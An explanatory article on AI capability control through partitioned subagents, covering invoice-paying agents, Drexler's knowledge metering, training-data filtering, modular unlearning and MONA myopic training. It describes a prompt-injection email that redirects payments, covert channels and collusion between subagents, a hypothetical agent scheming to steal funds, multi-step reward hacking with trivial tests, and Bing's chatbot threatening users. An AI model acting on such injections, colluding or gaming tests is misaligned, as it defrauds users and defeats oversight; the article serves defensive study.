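# Splitting an AI System into Small, Short-Lived Subagents with Restricted Communication

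## What it means to split an AI system into parts

A *partitioned system* is an AI system built from separate parts that can affect one another only through defined channels. Its designers give each part, or *subagent*, a small piece of the work and only the information that piece needs. Each subagent runs briefly, returns a short result and keeps no memory of the run. The usual alternative is an *unpartitioned agent*, a single model run that holds the whole task, all the information and all the permissions. Some researchers propose partitioning as a way to keep powerful AI within bounds, reasoning that a system can be very capable as a whole even if no single part has enough information, time or access to do serious harm alone.

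### Models, runs and subagents

The parts are nearly always large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A language model can't carry out actions by itself. It becomes an *agent* when developers wrap it in a second program, the *harness*, which runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into planning, acting and observing. The model writes out a step, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the step and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next one. A *run* is the whole sequence from the first instruction to the final answer.

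What a run can do depends on the underlying model's skill and on the run's context, tools and permissions. The *context* is everything the model can read during the run, including its instructions and any messages it receives. *Tools* are the functions the harness offers, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. *Permissions* determine which tool calls the harness allows, which it refuses and which need a person's approval. Many runs can use the same model at once, each with its own context.

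In a system with several parts, an *orchestrator* often divides the task, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. In the agent-building toolkit from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, the orchestrator calls a subagent much as it would call any other tool, by writing a prompt. The harness starts a fresh run with that prompt. The subagent works through its own loop, perhaps reading dozens of files, and returns only its final message, without the files or any failed attempts. Apart from some standing information about the project, the prompt is all that the subagent receives from its caller, so it lacks any file path or earlier decision that the orchestrator leaves out.

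### Limiting abilities and shaping aims

Partition is a form of *capability control*, which means preventing harm by limiting what an AI system can do. *Alignment* concerns what the system aims to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends. It treats alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for the developer's control, since strong enough safety measures might also control a misaligned system. Whether any measures are strong enough for a highly capable system is disputed. Partition mostly interests people who doubt that they can verify a model's aims and want some protection that does not depend on those aims.

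The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called the second approach "motivation selection". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the main methods of capability control. Boxing restricts contact between the system and the outside world. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting weakens the system itself, for instance by giving it less information, and tripwires shut it down when a test detects a forbidden action or an unexpected ability. Bostrom thought each of these was useful at best as a supplement. John Danaher's account of the chapter for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, explains that too much stunting makes the AI another piece of dumb software, while too little lets it overcome its handicaps. A strong enough reasoner might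 work out a good deal about other things even from data about peptide chemistry alone.

Partition combines boxing with stunting and applies both to each part separately. It responds to Bostrom's dilemma by heavily limiting each part, in the hope that combining the parts will restore the lost usefulness. However, combining them could also restore the danger.

### An assistant that pays invoices

A company might want an AI assistant to read its suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. If the assistant is an unpartitioned agent, a single run has access to the mailbox, the purchase orders, the suppliers' bank details and the company's bank account. When an invoice arrives, the model finds the matching order and pays it.

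Now an attacker sends an email with a line claiming that a supplier's bank details have changed and that the company must update its records and pay the balance today. The model may wrongly obey that line as an instruction, a failure called *prompt injection*. The run that reads the email can also change the records and move the money, so the model's judgement is the only safeguard. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn against this combination in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. In their example, a secure office assistant should never give one agent private data, untrusted outside content and unrestricted external communication at once.

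The partitioned version has three subagents:

1. The *reader* sees one email and nothing else. It fills in a form with three fields: order number, amount, due date.
2. The *checker* never sees the email. It compares the form with the company's purchase orders, and if the order is open and the amount agrees, it passes the payment on.
3. The *payer* sees only approved payments. It can send money to the account already on file for that order, and to no other.

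Only a person can change a supplier's bank details. The attacker's line still reaches the reader, which may follow it, but the form has no field for a new bank account. Accountants have long worked this way. Reid and colleagues include the separation of duties in human organisations, under which no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action, among the practices that carry over fairly directly to AI agents.

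Boxing the same assistant would look different. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed the purest case, an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions. An oracle for invoices would read every email, hold the details of every account and print its recommendations for a clerk, who would make the payments. The only barrier is around the whole system, so a single run can still hold all the information and any plan it has formed, and the clerk is the last safeguard. According to Danaher, Bostrom worried that a clever enough system could manipulate its human gatekeepers in such an arrangement.

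Partition puts barriers inside the system, between subagents. The payer can have access to a real bank account, which an oracle cannot, because the payer never reads anything a supplier wrote. An engineer can also combine the two methods by partitioning the system and running each subagent in its own sealed environment.

### What a designer can limit

A designer can set any of the six limits below on each part without setting the others. Most working systems use only a few.

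| Limit | What the designer sets | For the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The job and the form of the result | Turn one email into three fields |
| Knowledge | What the model learned in training, and what its context contains | One email; no orders, no bank details, no earlier correspondence |
| Computing resources | The size of the model, the number of steps, the processing time | A small model and a handful of steps |
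| Memory and lifespan | How long a run lasts and what carries over to the next | The run ends after one email and saves nothing |
| Permissions | Which tools the part can call, and on what | No tools at all |
| Channels | Which parts it can send to or hear from, and in what form | One form to the checker; nothing comes back |

Some of these are much easier to impose than others. Taking a tool away is simple, and it works regardless of what the model would have done with it. Knowledge is harder to restrict. The bank details are easy to keep out of the reader's context, but a model trained on a large share of the internet already knows a fair amount about how invoices, banks and fraud work. Restricting that knowledge requires controlling the training as well, which Drexler (2015) proposed in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* under the name *knowledge metering*. The strictest rule for memory is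 *checkpoint/restart*, in which every task starts from the same saved state, so nothing from one task reaches the next.

Hyland and colleagues separate hard constraints, such as a fixed computation budget or a ban on outside communication, from soft ones, such as a penalty for side effects. An instruction in the prompt is softer still, because it works only if the model follows it. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of defences for agents, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) find that many recent designs share the idea that safety improves when the surrounding structure, rather than the prompt, enforces a boundary. For example, a harness can leave out the bank tool instead of relying on the agent to obey the instruction "Do not touch the bank account".

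A part can be narrow and still be good at its own job. Hyland and colleagues note that a calculator is about as good at arithmetic as anything can be, even though it cannot prove a theorem.

A *channel* is a permitted route by which one part can pass information to another, and its *capacity* is the largest number of bits it can carry per use. If a part can send any one of $N$ messages, the capacity is $\log_2 N$ bits, so a yes or no carries 1 bit. If the reader's form allows 10,000 order numbers, amounts up to $100,000 in whole cents (10 million values) and 365 due dates, it has about $3.65 \times 10^{13}$ possible states, or roughly 45 bits. A free-text message of 2,000 characters, drawn from the 95 or so printable characters on an English keyboard, can carry more than 13,000 bits. The message has room for a persuasive argument or a working piece of malicious code, while the form has hardly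 any.

The sum covers only the routes that the designer had in mind. It leaves out *covert channels*, which are routes that nobody intended to carry information. For example, if the checker can measure how long the reader takes to reply, the reader's delays can carry information. Shared files are a more ordinary case. Reid and colleagues count reading from and writing to a common file system as a link between agents, just as they count a message.

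### Three layouts

How the channels connect the parts matters as much as how wide they are.

The invoice system is a *one-way pipeline*, in which each part passes its result to the next and receives nothing back. A reader that has gone wrong can mislead the checker, but the payer cannot influence the reader. This also makes the system rigid. If the checker finds the due date unreadable, it cannot return the invoice to the reader for another try, so somebody has to design a route for such cases or send them to a person.

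In a *hub*, an orchestrator exchanges messages with every subagent, but the subagents can't communicate directly with one another. A hub handles surprises much better, since the orchestrator can send a form back or call for a second opinion. But the orchestrator also sees every message. Hyland and colleagues point out that if coordination requires a highly capable agent with unrestricted access to all information and tools, the designers have rebuilt the unpartitioned agent one level up. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, or using several that check one another.

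An *open network* lets any part message any other, so the number of channels grows quickly as parts are added. Ten parts need 9 one-way channels in a pipeline, 18 in a hub (one each way between the orchestrator and each of nine subagents), and 90 in an open network. Each agent's behaviour in an open network depends on many others, and Reid and colleagues observe that linked agents in general show behaviour that no individual agent's design fully predicts. The open network is the least promising of the three layouts for capability control, although it may suit work in which the parts need to negotiate.

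### Subagents in present products

Commercial agents already use subagents, mainly for speed and to save context. For a snapshot of mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that systems of deliberately connected agents were rare except in coding tools, where an orchestrator starts workers to handle subtasks in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also run in stages, with a router that hands each query to a specialist. But the router passes on all the original context, which is nearly the opposite of partition.

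Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives practical reasons for using subagents. In a long session, every file and tangent stays in the context, which slows responses and raises the cost. A subagent can read twenty files and return a summary. Several subagents can work in parallel, and one that has not seen the earlier discussion can review code without inheriting its assumptions. The guide advises against subagents for small jobs and for work in which each step needs the full output of the previous one. It also describes pipelines with separate subagents for design, implementation and testing. By default, each subagent in such a pipeline reports to the main conversation, which acts as a hub.

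The default settings matter more here than the layout. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent runs on the same model as the main conversation unless someone chooses another. It inherits that conversation's permission settings and nearly all of its tools. If the user has switched off permission prompts for the main session, a stricter setting on the subagent has no effect. Some options weaken the separation further. A subagent can keep a memory directory that persists across conversations, and a "fork" starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. By default, the model also determines when to create subagents and how many, and subagents can create more of their own.

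This use of subagents is not yet capability control, because the main conversation keeps the whole task and broad permissions. The product is an unpartitioned agent with helpers. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, though, since Anthropic lists tool restrictions among the benefits of subagents, partly to reduce the risk of unintended actions, and Claude Code's built-in subagent for exploring code has no tools for writing or editing files. A developer can also cap a subagent's turns, choose a smaller model for it or limit it to a few tools. The product therefore has controls for several of the six limits, but most of them stay off until someone chooses to use them.

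### The claims and the disputes

Supporters claim four benefits for splitting a system into parts: each part is weaker than an undivided agent would be, short-lived parts have less scope for long-range planning, narrow channels keep a failure from spreading, and people can more easily inspect work that arrives in separate pieces. Sceptics question whether hard tasks can practically be split. This is the central question for *factored cognition*, the attempt to solve a hard problem through small questions, each answered without sight of the whole. Sceptics also warn of *collusion*, in which the parts cooperate against the purposes of the people who run the system. Finally, they doubt that the combined system will stay as limited as its parts, since the reason for combining them is to get abilities that none of them has alone.

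## The case for small parts that know little

An AI system usually needs several abilities at once to cause serious harm. To rob the company in the invoice example, an agent would need to know how the company's payments work, plan several steps ahead, access the bank account and avoid attracting attention. If no part of the system has all of these abilities, no part can carry out the theft alone, whatever its goals.

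For this argument to work, a part must really lack any ability that the designers withhold from it, and the other parts must be unable to supply that ability. The first condition concerns single parts, while the second concerns the whole system. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on the first, at least where the missing ability is a body of knowledge.

### Drexler's empty learner

Drexler based his 2015 report on this view of danger. On the path he feared, a system improves itself without guidance, gains broad knowledge of the world, develops long-range goals, makes plans of global scope and finds effective means to carry them out. He tried to interrupt this sequence by limiting what the system knows, because a specific plan for acting on the outside world has to contain facts about it.

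He also chose a hard case. AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, commercial pressure guarantees that people will use them, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. His proposal puts the first of these conditions to use. He writes AI-driven improvement as an operation:

$$\text{Improve}(\text{base AI},\ \text{object AI},\ \text{metric}) \rightarrow \text{new AI}$$

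The base AI rewrites the object AI to score better on a metric. If the metric is intelligence, repeating this step produces runaway improvement. Drexler instead uses *minimum description length* (MDL), which measures how compactly the system can be written down. The new AI should be as small as possible, but it must still be able to learn a broad range of subjects from suitable lessons. He calls this step *distillation*.

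The learner loses facts first, because they take up space and a teacher can easily restore them. Drexler compares the result to an infant, who knows no language but can learn any. The learner couldn't recover the lost facts by reasoning alone, which can't reveal, for example, the sounds English speakers use for "dog". Much of biology similarly depends on historical accident, and chemistry depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Mathematics, logic, statistics and similar subjects would probably remain.

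Distillation should remove plans along with the facts they contain. A hostile system might try to hide a plan inside machinery that the learner needs, but Drexler expects distillation to replace that machinery with something new and simpler, which would discard the plan without anyone having to find it. The system doing the distillation may be the one under suspicion, however, which weakens this argument. Drexler's fallback is to start again from an earlier saved version that gives no cause for concern. That assumes dangerous agency arrives later than the ability to improve AI, and that developers can tell which saved version is harmless.

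Once developers have the empty learner, they make many copies and teach each one a single specialty from an audited curriculum, a process called knowledge metering. Because each copy starts out almost empty, the curriculum roughly limits which accidental facts it can hold, even if nobody can read its internal workings. One copy might become a theorem prover and another a designer of hypersonic aircraft. A second round of distillation can strip out whatever the specialty doesn't need, including the ability to go on learning, and checkpoint/restart can stop facts from building up between tasks.

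Finally, the specialists exchange work through fixed interfaces, in the formal language of their field, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. An aerodynamics specialist that can output only shapes and pressures has no obvious way to appeal to its operator.

Drexler acknowledged a weak point, which is that a part could infer what it was not given. A designer can often be sure that a part will not deduce a vocabulary it has never seen. But he thought it might be extraordinarily hard to judge how much more a clever system could work out from samples of everyday knowledge about the world.

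### An engineering office made of specialists

The appendix to Drexler's report applies the recipe to engineering design. The table's last column follows from the interfaces he describes, although he doesn't state it for each part.

| Part | Takes in | Hands on | Never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch bot | The user's words and drawings | Annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria | How to solve the engineering problem |
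| Specification generator | Those diagrams and tables | A formal, physical description of the task | The conversation behind them |
| Specification explainer | Physical descriptions, including requirements that conflict | Material the bot can present | How anyone found the design |
| Design generators | The formal description and older designs | Candidate designs | Who wants the design, or why |
| Design evaluators | Candidates, physical criteria and simulation results | Scores | What people will do with the design |
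| Curator | Designs that are new and perform well | Indexed entries in a catalogue | Which user or project a design served |

Suppose a user wants a lighter bracket to hold a camera under a drone. The bot discusses the request with the user and produces a marked-up diagram. The specification generator reduces the diagram to four bolt positions, a load, a range of vibration and a maximum mass. The design generators propose shapes that fit these numbers, perhaps starting from old brackets in the catalogue, and the evaluators run the candidates through a simulator and score them. The explainer turns the best one into something the bot can show the user. If the user asks for changes, the cycle repeats. The input to the design generators and evaluators describes a piece of metal under load and doesn't mention a camera, a drone or a person.

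A part that knew about aircraft might still guess from a mass limit and a pattern of vibration that the task involved a small aircraft. Drexler accepts that some tasks carry information about the outside world, so he wants the parts to lack background knowledge as well as information about the particular case. The catalogue is a deliberate exception to forgetting. It lets the system accumulate engineering experience, but only as designs in a compact standard form.

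The bot is the most worrying part because it has the best opportunity to manipulate someone. It understands human language, knows its users' preferences and talks to them all day, but it has no role in the engineering itself. The scheme keeps social and technical skill in separate parts, with a formal specification between them.

### From ignorance to bounded tasks

Four years later Drexler put much less weight on ignorance. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task for people or for other services. One service is building new services, so the collection can have general intelligence without containing a single general agent. Drexler's main example is translation. A translator would do better with deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it still takes in one text, puts out another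 and stops. Drexler argues that if developers optimise such a system for quality and efficiency, it will spend its computation only on translating. Safety then comes from the bounded task, so broad knowledge is acceptable. The argument fits translation well, but it fits open-ended tasks such as running a business less well, since doing them efficiently may involve a good deal of strategy.

Hyland and colleagues combine the two approaches in their 2026 position paper. They describe an AI system by its *capability profile*, a chart with one axis each for reasoning, knowledge, coding, planning, scheming and manipulation. Enlarging a single general model increases all of these abilities, including scheming and manipulation. A system of *bounded agents* has specialists such as a planner, a coder and an information retriever, each strong mainly in its own specialty, as well as a monitor and a verifier.

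An agent is bounded with respect to a set of goals if some limit on its information, design, resources or available actions stops it from achieving all of them perfectly or without cost. The paper illustrates this with two chess programs. One looks up positions in a table of past games and repeats the move that worked best, while the other calculates ahead. The first improves with more memory but not with more thinking time, which is what the second needs. Designers therefore have to know which resource limits a part's performance before they can weaken it on purpose. Hyland and colleagues concede that existing theories don't tell designers which limits will produce which profile of abilities. Most techniques for shrinking models aim to preserve abilities, which is the opposite of what partition needs.

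The parts communicate through *typed interfaces*, which specify the kinds of input a part accepts and the kinds of result it returns. The reader's form in the invoice system is an example. The paper also recommends separating planning from execution, proposal from approval, knowledge from authority, and access to information from communication with outsiders. The invoice system already separates proposal, approval and execution.

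Hyland and colleagues accept that their approach gives less general capability for each unit of computation. Their case rests largely on analogies with organisms, firms and markets, where limited members achieve a great deal together. The chart is harder to accept as a design target, because it treats planning and scheming as separate axes when scheming is largely planning with a concealed aim. It isn't clear how anyone would build a system that is good at planning but bad at scheming.

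### The "least" principles

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its job requires. Ozzie Gooen's *The Family of “Least X” Principles*, part of the Delegation Risk Framework, extends this principle to other properties of an AI component, including intelligence, memory, connections and computing power. Three of his principles directly concern what a component knows.

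*Least context* means that a component shouldn't know which other components exist, how they fit together, the organisation's long-term aims, or anything about a user beyond the immediate task. *Least scope* restricts the subjects a component deals with, the kinds of input and output it handles and how far ahead its actions reach.

*Least generality* means that the designer should build a component with the least general method that does the job. Gooen ranks six options, from fixed rules and ordinary algorithms, through narrow and then general language models, to systems that learn their own strategies by trial and error. In the invoice system, the checker only compares a form with a list of purchase orders, so it doesn't need a language model. A few dozen lines of ordinary code would do. Such code contains no knowledge of fraud, cannot follow an instruction hidden in an email, and is short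 enough for a person to read.

The principles apply independently. For example, Gooen would give a code-writing component plenty of intelligence, but no memory between tasks, no view of the live system and no permission to install what it writes.

The list is best treated as a set of suggestions. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site*, Gooen says he wrote the site in a few days with substantial help from Claude, that experts have not closely reviewed most of it, and that nobody has validated its recommendations in working systems. Some of the site's claims are also too strong. For example, a model trained only to summarise papers may be less able to scheme, but the site gives no evidence that it can't.

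### Leaving subjects out of the training data

Unlike Drexler's empty learner, present language models start with broad knowledge from their training. However, researchers have trained smaller models with particular subjects left out of their training. They mostly wanted to prevent misuse by people, but their results also show how ignorant a subagent can be.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning knowledge related to biological weapons, using a fairly harmless set of exam questions as a stand-in for that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, each on 550 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter filter deleted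 all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of the material for a final training phase. A gentler, two-stage filter added a second program, which reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and restored nearly half of them. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that asked them to rate each answer separately, and they showed no observed loss in unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted learning the filtered material during 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

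O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models an open-book exam, with 1,000 questions written from the summaries of biology papers and the relevant summary included in the context. This time the filtered models performed well even though they had never learned the subject, because they could read the summary.

A part stays ignorant of a subject only while its channels keep that subject out, so a single message from a better-informed part can undo expensive filtering of its training data. Designers therefore have to control what a part sees in its context as well as what it learns in training. But they can also give an ignorant part the one page its task requires and withhold the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version of this for models that a company runs itself, where the company could limit a database of sensitive knowledge to trusted users.

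Removing entire documents is fairly crude, because a medical sentence may appear in an otherwise harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They tried to produce models that know biology but not medicine, at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the usual training to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

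Hyland and colleagues want bounded agents to recognise the limits of their competence, but a model with no medical knowledge might fail to identify a question as medical. Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse health questions. The model trained without medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

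Filtering has a limit that greater precision won't remove. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from *propensities*, such as a tendency to produce abuse or to comply with harmful requests. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had not reliably made models safer, and sometimes made them easier to attack. The researchers suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a propensity can emerge from almost anything. If they are right, filtering can make a badly behaved part less capable but can't make it behave well.

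### Confining a skill to a removable part

A company that wanted ten subagents, each lacking different knowledge, would have to filter the training data ten ways and train ten models, which is far too expensive at the largest scale. The alternative is to train one network and confine its knowledge of each sensitive subject to a region that the developer can switch off.

After each batch of text, training uses a calculated quantity called the gradient to adjust the model's parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a way to control which parameters are adjusted. The developer labels the text and blocks some of the adjustments according to the label, so that a passage on biology, for instance, can change only a small reserved region of the model. Setting that region to zero afterwards should remove the model's knowledge of biology and leave the rest of its knowledge intact.

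In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried an improved version on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the units that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other internal units for biology. After they erased the reserved region, the model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology to the ordinary level, compared with 50 for a model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure. The method slowed the learning of everything else by about 5 to 6%.

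The method also works surprisingly well when there are mistakes in the labels. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and deliberately left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would become from just under 1 million tokens. Apparently, once labelled examples have established a region for a subject, most unlabelled examples end up there too.

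The design closest to what partition needs comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add small modules to each layer of a network, one for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the core that is always active, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch that the developer sets to 1 or 0. The researchers made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Four switches allow 16 combinations, so a partitioned system could in principle run 16 differently informed kinds of subagent from a single trained model. Turning on several modules together did not noticeably weaken any of them.

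Roland and colleagues measured how much knowledge remained after removal, on a scale where 1 is an ordinary model's knowledge. A score of 0.6 means an ordinary model would have predicted the text equally well after 60% of its training. With complete labels, the method performed about as well as training on filtered data. When half the labels were missing, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering scored 0.85. Neither score is close to zero, but much of what helps predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which the core keeps. The researchers think this explains why removal looked weakest in their smallest models. The separation improved steadily from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

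Turning off a part of the system doesn't prove that the rest lacks its skill, though. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) cautions about a related design that turning off a private module shows only that the module did not run. The shared parameters may have acquired a similar skill.

### A commercial test

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot attempted a removal at a much larger scale. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and the company planned to let anyone download it. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot announced the curbs amid growing fears that autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company took cyberattack material out of the training data. The model's score on a hacking test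 fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro without the removal had gained 57.5 percentage points over its predecessor, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. The weakened model was still far better at hacking than its unrestricted predecessor.

There are two plausible reasons. First, Moonshot may have filtered too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model shares its base with K3 and differs mainly in later training. If so, the base had probably learned a good deal about hacking before Moonshot removed anything, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Second, the model may have picked up the skill from other training. Moonshot had greatly increased its reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, and finding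 a security hole in a program is much like finding a bug. We can't tell from the published scores how much each reason contributed, but the second would apply even if Moonshot had filtered everything from the start.

### Whether useful and dangerous skills come apart

Hyland and colleagues object to their own proposal on the grounds that useful work may require planning, persuasion, technical knowledge or strategic reasoning, all of which can serve harmful ends. Drexler made a similar point about his engineering system in 2015. He wrote that working out the means to an end is a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning. Roland and colleagues add that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

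The experiments suggest that success depends on what a designer wants to remove from a model. Specialised facts can be removed fairly well, though with some damage to knowledge of neighbouring fields. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little biology along with their medicine, and Shilov and colleagues found that a filter strict enough to catch most of the stray biology also damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. Removing general skills looks unlikely to work. None of these experiments removed planning or persuasion from a model and left it useful, and in the Kimi case, which comes closest to testing a practical skill, most of the ability survived.

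The experiments also provide little evidence about Drexler's worry over inference, because the filtered models were small and most of the tests measured recall or text prediction. A model that reasons much better might work out some of what its developers left out, especially where it follows from general principles.

Hyland and colleagues largely concede the objection. They write that bounding is not a complete solution to dual use, and they call for monitoring, outside verification and human oversight in high-risk fields. But they argue that bounding can still separate the components of harm. For example, one part may know how to commit fraud but have no authority to pay anyone, and another may be able to draw up a plan but be unable to carry it out.

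This is a good reply, and it changes the case for ignorant parts. The evidence only partly supports the hope that training can make a part ignorant of a subject. Keeping a part ignorant of its situation is much easier, because a designer can do that today, with any model, by leaving information out of the context. Removing a subject from training is worth the expense mainly where a small body of facts is dangerous in itself, as with biological weapons.

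Some jobs require a component to have extensive knowledge, access and independence all at once, which leaves its designer little to withhold. One of Gooen's examples is a component that checks the security of a live system. It has to understand the architecture, read the real settings and reject unsafe code without waiting for permission. Its designer can still restrict its answer to "accept" or "reject", and limit how long it runs and what it remembers afterwards.

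## The case for short-lived parts that forget

Serious harm usually takes time as well as knowledge. To rob the company in the invoice example, an agent might have to pay small bills correctly for weeks, learn when the accountant goes on holiday, prepare a false supplier record and wait for a large payment. It would need to keep track of its aim and progress throughout. The reader subagent in the partitioned version handles one email and ends, so it can't later exploit anything it sets up.

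Designers can get this effect by stopping a part from carrying anything forward while the system runs, or by training the model without rewarding actions whose benefits come only later. Either method can fail without the other. A model with no memory may still have learned in training to act for later gains, and one trained without rewards for delayed benefits may still have access to a long and detailed memory.

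### Starting every task from the same state

Developers limit a part at run time by freezing the model's parameters, so that nothing it reads during a task changes it permanently. The harness then gives each task a fresh context, caps the number of steps and deletes the working files afterwards. Most commercial models already have frozen parameters between releases, so in practice the limit depends on what the harness allows to pass from one run to the next.

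Checkpoint/restart is the strict version, in which the harness passes nothing from one task to the next. Drexler considered it natural engineering practice as well as a safety measure. A system that begins every task in the same state behaves consistently, and engineers can reproduce a fault by running the task again.

The obvious drawback is that the system never gets better with experience. Drexler's catalogue of past designs partly makes up for this. He compares it to *memoization*, in which a program stores the result of a calculation so that it can look it up next time. The catalogue is in effect a growing set of if-then rules, such as "if a bracket has to carry this load over this distance, start from that shape." An entry with adjustable dimensions takes less space than many individual brackets and covers more cases, so compression makes the catalogue more useful as well as limiting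 what it can carry. Drexler thought the same approach would work for theorems and digital circuits. It would work much less well for customer service, where nobody has a compact standard form for recording what was learned from past complaints.

Another argument for short lives comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are a normal product of systems with many interacting components. The worst cases are *tightly coupled* systems, in which a change in one component quickly affects the others, leaving operators little time to step in. One remedy is *just-in-time assembly*, bringing components together only when a job needs them. For example, a nuclear fuel plant that keeps little enriched uranium in stock is less likely to assemble a critical mass by accident.

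An AI system built this way would load a specialist part when a task arrives, run it and unload it. The parts would spend less time in contact, so they would have fewer chances to affect one another in unforeseen ways. People could check the work between runs. The gaps would also interrupt slow schemes such as bribery, which takes an offer, a reply and perhaps a counter-offer. A part that has been unloaded before the reply arrives cannot answer it. The comparison with uranium is imperfect, though, because an AI part might leave instructions for the next one, which a batch of uranium cannot do.

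Microsoft used a crude form of forgetting in 2023. Its new Bing chatbot had threatened users and tried to make them doubt plain facts, and very long conversations seemed to make this more likely. The company limited each session to 5 turns, after which users had to start again with an empty context, and capped each user at 50 turns per day. The limits seem to have helped, but they are only weak evidence that forgetting prevents planning, because the behavior apparently came from the model getting confused in long contexts rather than from a plan.

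### Training without a reward for later steps

A restarted model keeps what it learned in training, including any habit of preparing for later rewards. Such habits can come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward function is imperfect, the model may learn *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well but that the designer would reject if they understood it. A *multi-step* reward hack needs at least two steps to get the high score.

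The best-developed form of myopic training comes from Google DeepMind, where Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose, in each state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ that maximises

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a single step, $T$ is the last step of the task, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The expected sum is what teaches a model to set things up in advance. MONA deletes it and maximises only

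$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this estimate on what the action actually led to. The model can still learn to take useful preparatory steps, but only those that make sense to the overseer in advance.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.9, because the overseer checks only that each test is correct. The program then earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. With $\gamma = 1$, ordinary training gives thorough tests a total of 1.5 and trivial tests a total of 1.9, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA gives both kinds of tests 0.9 at the first step, so it doesn't train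 the model to favor either.

Farquhar and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. They used the same rewards for both methods and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. Models trained the ordinary way wrote simple tests and code that passed them without solving the whole problem. They earned high measured reward, but their code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers prompted it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this subtly affected what it learned.

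In the second experiment, a model assessed loan applications in two steps. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made the decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

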